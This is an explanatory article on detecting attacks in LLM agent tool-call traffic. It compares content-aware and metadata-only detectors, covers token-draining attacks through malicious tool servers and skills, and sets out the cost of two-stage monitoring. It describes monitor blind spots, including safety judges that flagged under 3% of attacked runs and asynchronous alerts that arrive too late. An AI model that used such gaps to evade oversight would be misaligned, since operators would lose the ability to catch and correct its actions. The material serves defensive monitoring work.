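*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares detectors that can read what passes between an agent and its tools with detectors that cannot. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 ordinary sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, on 80 tasks such as managing files and calendars. In the attacked sessions, someone had altered the arguments of tool calls, their results, or both.

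One version of the detector used only metadata: the name of each tool, a hash of the arguments (a number computed from their text) and the length of the response. The other used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

Zavrak scored the detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

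| Information available | AUROC, tasks shared between training and test | AUROC, no tasks shared |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | **0.640** |
| Content | 0.992 | **0.891** |

With metadata alone, the attacked session got the higher score only 64 times in 100. A set of decision trees that used content did better than the neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.975.

The two columns differ because each task uses its own set of tools. If sessions from the same task appear in both training and test data, a detector can learn which tool patterns belonged to attacked sessions and recognise the task instead of the attack. This inflated the metadata score by 25.8 percentage points. An operator who tests a detector on past runs should therefore exclude whole tasks from the training data, not just individual runs.

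The study does not directly test alarms based on a forecast, because the detector had no estimate of how much work each task should take. The detector also reduced each session to the average and maximum of its calls' features, so five identical calls would have looked nearly the same as 500. The finding still matters for monitors that run on OpenTelemetry's default settings, which omit the call arguments and results where most of the evidence of these attacks appeared.

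The content scores may also be too high, because all the attacked sessions came from one model and the ordinary ones from eight. Zavrak acknowledges that the detector may have partly learned that model's style. Even with that possible advantage, in one test run a neural network using content found 87% of the sessions in which both arguments and results had changed, but only 37% of those in which just the arguments had.

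*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about the number of calls. The software it describes learns from ordinary runs which tools follow which, and under what conditions. For example, it might learn that an agent at a clinic sends patients with knee pain to orthopaedics. It then flags runs that break the usual order or conditions.

The researchers tested it on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that submits purchase requests. Each agent had 1,300 ordinary runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed a new, malicious sequence of calls, and the other half followed a familiar sequence for the wrong reasons.

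| Agent | Average calls, ordinary runs | Average calls, new sequence | Average calls, familiar sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 4.67 | **3.41** | 6.63 |
| Purchasing | 9.00 | **7.29** | 10.19 |

The malicious sequences were shorter on average than the ordinary ones, so an upper limit on calls would have missed most of them. Ordinary sequences were 42% longer than malicious ones at the clinic and 13% longer in purchasing, differences well within the variation expected between sound runs. In this test, the order and content of the calls were much better evidence of malice than their number.

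With its best model for the clinic, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal runs. Its published scores imply about 10 false alarms among 300 ordinary runs. It also caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that a technology company's own testers had planted in a working agent. In one of these sequences, the agent took its usual five steps in a different order, writing its report before verifying the results.

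Both simulated agents follow a set workflow, which suits a method that learns the usual order of steps. The method would probably raise more false alarms for an agent investigating a failing build, which has no usual order.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing excess. Its dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them normal. The researchers made the other half by inserting an error into a good run and having a language model continue from there. About a third of the abnormal runs contain loops or detours. The researchers call a run inefficient if a shorter one could have achieved the same result, which is the standard of necessary volume.

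A small model with 4 billion parameters, trained to find these errors, scored 81.8% on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, up from 70.4% before training. In one example, an agent in a simulated household repeated a cleaning step. The untrained model passed the run because the agent reached its goal, while the trained model flagged the repetition. But the overall score also covers failed tasks and agents that carried on when they should have stopped, so it doesn't specifically measure how well the model detects excess. Also, a language model wrote the errors, and real ones may be harder to spot.

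Abnormal runs were far more common in these tests than an operator would normally see. The next table gives the likelihood ratios calculated from the results and shows how often each detector's alarms would be right if 10 runs in 100,000 were divergent. The figures for TrajAD assume that it makes about as many mistakes on normal runs as on abnormal ones.

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Alarms that would be right |
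|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic | 96% | 3% | 29 | 0.3% |
| Zavrak, decision trees, RAS-Eval | 93% | 7% | 13 | 0.1% |
| TrajAD, all tasks | 82% | 17% | 5 | 0.05% |
| Zavrak, decision trees, ATBench | 64% | 27% | 2 | 0.02% |

ATBench contains about 1,000 curated sessions, most only two or three calls long. On RAS-Eval, where 86% of sessions were attacked, nearly 99% of the decision trees' alarms would be right. If only 1 in 10,000 sessions were attacked, the same detector would raise more than 700 false alarms for each correct one.

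Zavrak cites a still weaker detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic records, that flagged 66.7% of ordinary sessions. Even if it caught every attack, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.5.

The tests are also too small to show whether a detector's false alarm rate is as low as an operator needs. Zero false alarms in 300 ordinary runs would rule out only rates above about 1%.

### When the volume is the harm

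Some attacks aim to use up the victim's tokens, computing power or money. In these cases the excess use is itself the loss, so an alarm about volume doesn't need to prove anything about the agent's purpose. A run that uses 60 times the expected tokens costs roughly 60 times as much whether an attacker, a bug or bad luck caused it, and the alarm is false only if the work was worth that much.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that works through a malicious tool server, a service that supplies tools to agents. The tests used six models and 464 queries that each needed a single tool. In *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the attack comes from a malicious skill, an add-on that users install in the personal agent OpenClaw. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built into business software, where the customer typically pays a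 subscription and the provider pays for whatever the agent uses.

| Study | Rise in usage | Was the task still completed? | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 66 to **658** times the output tokens | In 76% to 96% of queries, along with the excess | Text filter ineffective; self-checks and safety judges flagged under 3%; caps limited the cost |
| Dong and colleagues | 2.7 to 16.4 times the input tokens | In 8 of 9 configurations | None |
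| Yu and colleagues | 1.4 to 94 times the calls, requests or time | All runs passed the original checks | Five scanners flagged 0 of 22 tools; four research detectors flagged 0 to 6 |

The figure of 658 comes from Mistral Large, whose average output rose from 87 tokens per query to 57,255. Energy use rose by 100 to 560 times across the models, and other work on the same machines slowed to about half its usual speed. Most of the answers were correct, so an operator who checked only for correctness would have noticed little.

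The defences that failed checked for suspicious text or unsafe behaviour, and the attacked runs contained little of either. But the attack raised the models' average output from between 87 and 1,298 tokens per query to between 57,255 and 90,298. A threshold anywhere between those two ranges would have separated the averages. Zhou and colleagues did not test a forecast-based alarm, but they recommend defences built on baselines of normal behaviour. Single-tool queries are unusually predictable, though, so the gap would probably be narrower in longer tasks.

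Token caps and limits on tool calls reduced the cost of the attack but didn't stop it, because the agent used up whatever allowance it had. If an operator sets a budget at three times normal use, an attacker can still triple the bill on every run. The operator therefore also needs an alarm to detect when many runs are reaching their budgets.

The smaller increases in *Clawdrain* are much harder to detect. The table shows the strongest of the three settings Dong and colleagues tested. Fresh input excludes tokens that the provider read from its cache.

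| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Input tokens, under attack | Rise in total input | Rise in fresh input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 times | 16.4 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 times | **1.5 times** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 times | **1.6 times** |

The ratios are approximate because the ordinary requests were comparable to the attacked ones but not identical. Claude's run was also the only one that failed to return the expected result.

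If sound runs vary as much as the coding runs that *TokenCast* analysed, with a log standard deviation of about 0.75, their 95th percentile is 3.4 times the median. DeepSeek's attacked run would fall below that percentile and set off no alarm, and even Gemini's would have a scale ratio of only 4.8. If the agent handles only one kind of simple request, its runs should vary less and the same attack would stand out more.

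A monitor that tracked only fresh input would have missed much of the attack on DeepSeek and Claude, because most of the extra tokens came from rereading the history. A monitor meant to control cost should therefore also track total input.

The three models also need separate baselines. Gemini used 57,363 tokens under the weakest setting, which is less than Claude used for an ordinary request.

In *OverServe*, the size of the attack depended largely on the limit that stopped it. An agent that had to create a channel and post a message normally made 5 calls. Under attack, it made 42 calls with a limit of 40 turns, and 200 in a similar attack with a limit of 200 iterations. The large ratios in this study therefore partly reflect how high the limits were. Yu and colleagues also selected the tasks and often reported the largest count they recorded, so their results show what is possible rather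 than what is typical.

Pre-approval checks missed the problem because each part of the attack looked acceptable alone, and the agent made only about 5 calls when the system was otherwise idle. The provider could see the excess only by measuring call volume in live use. The record would then have shown that most of the calls went to one tool and came long after the agent had finished its original work. A legitimate agent waiting for a slow job can produce the same pattern, so the pattern justifies investigation more than an automatic verdict.

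An agent can use extra tokens without making extra calls. Yu and colleagues cite *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks in which tool results stay in the agent's history and enlarge the input to later model calls. A monitor that counted only calls would miss this growth, as it would miss the long file in the earlier 40-call run.

### A cheap count and then a closer reading

Reading a full run requires a capable model or a person, so a two-stage monitor first counts calls, which takes almost no compute, and uses the count to choose which runs to read.

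In the opening example, the count selects 1,009 runs out of 100,000. If a closer reading costs $0.20 per run, reading every run would cost $20,000 and reading only the selected ones would cost about $200. Suppose this second stage is as accurate as Zavrak's decision trees were on RAS-Eval and makes its mistakes independently of the count.

| Stage | Divergent runs remaining | Sound runs remaining | Share that are divergent |
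|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| After the count | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the closer reading | 8.3 | 71 | **10.5%** |

At ten minutes per run, a person needs about 13 hours to check the remaining 79 runs, instead of 168 hours for 1,009. The detector is nearly useless by itself at this base rate, but it removes most of the false alarms when applied after a count.

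Because the second stage discards false alarms, the threshold for the count can be lower than if the count were used alone. Flagging 5% of sound runs instead of 1% would raise the cost of reading flagged runs to about $1,000, which may be worth paying to catch more of the moderately large divergent runs. It would also leave about 355 false alarms for people to check after the second stage, so staff time may be a tighter limit than money.

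The count still limits how many divergent runs the monitor can find. If only 4 of the 10 divergent runs are unusually large, the second stage never receives the other 6, however good it is. Other simple checks can select some of them, such as checks for an unexpected destination or a destructive command. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would probably miss them. If 6 of 99,000 unflagged runs are divergent, a sample of 1,000 has about a 6% chance of including any of them. Sampling is better at revealing common problems, such as an agent that reads whole tables in one run out of ten.

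The second-stage reviewer also has to check specifically whether the task accounts for the extra work. The safety judges that Zhou and colleagues tested flagged under 3% of the attacked runs. If one of them reviewed the volume alarms, it would dismiss more than 97% of the correct ones. To judge whether the work is excessive, a reviewer needs the declared task, the forecast and the scale ratio.

An alarm based on counts also sends the longest runs to review, and the judge in Do and colleagues' study handled those worst. Software should therefore calculate totals and count repetitions for the reviewing model, so that it doesn't have to keep count while it reads.

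Google sells a monitor with this general design. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses statistics and lightweight machine-learning models to flag unusual sessions. The second analyses those sessions and produces a verdict with a plain-language explanation. The third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The service checks for resource exhaustion and endless loops, as well as tool misuse, abuse of privileges and agents that abandon their assigned role.

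The overview does not specify which statistics the first layer uses, so the number of calls may be one of several or may not be included. The service also requires operators to record the text of prompts and responses. That gives the later layers the content that Zavrak found so useful, but operators must then keep sensitive data that many of them leave out of their logs.

The analysis runs separately from the agent, in what Google Cloud calls near real time. This avoids slowing the agent down, but the agent can act before a result arrives. The service could help stop a loop that lasts for days, but a one-command deletion would be over before anyone saw the alert.

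Operators have to request access, and the agents must run on Google's platform. The overview gives no detection rate or false alarm rate, so operators can't use it to calculate how much one of the service's alarms proves. They can estimate the detection rate by staging divergent runs in a test system, and the false alarm rate by checking alerts on live work. Estimating the false alarm rate takes much more data. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.01%, an operator needs about 30,000 sound runs with no false alarms.
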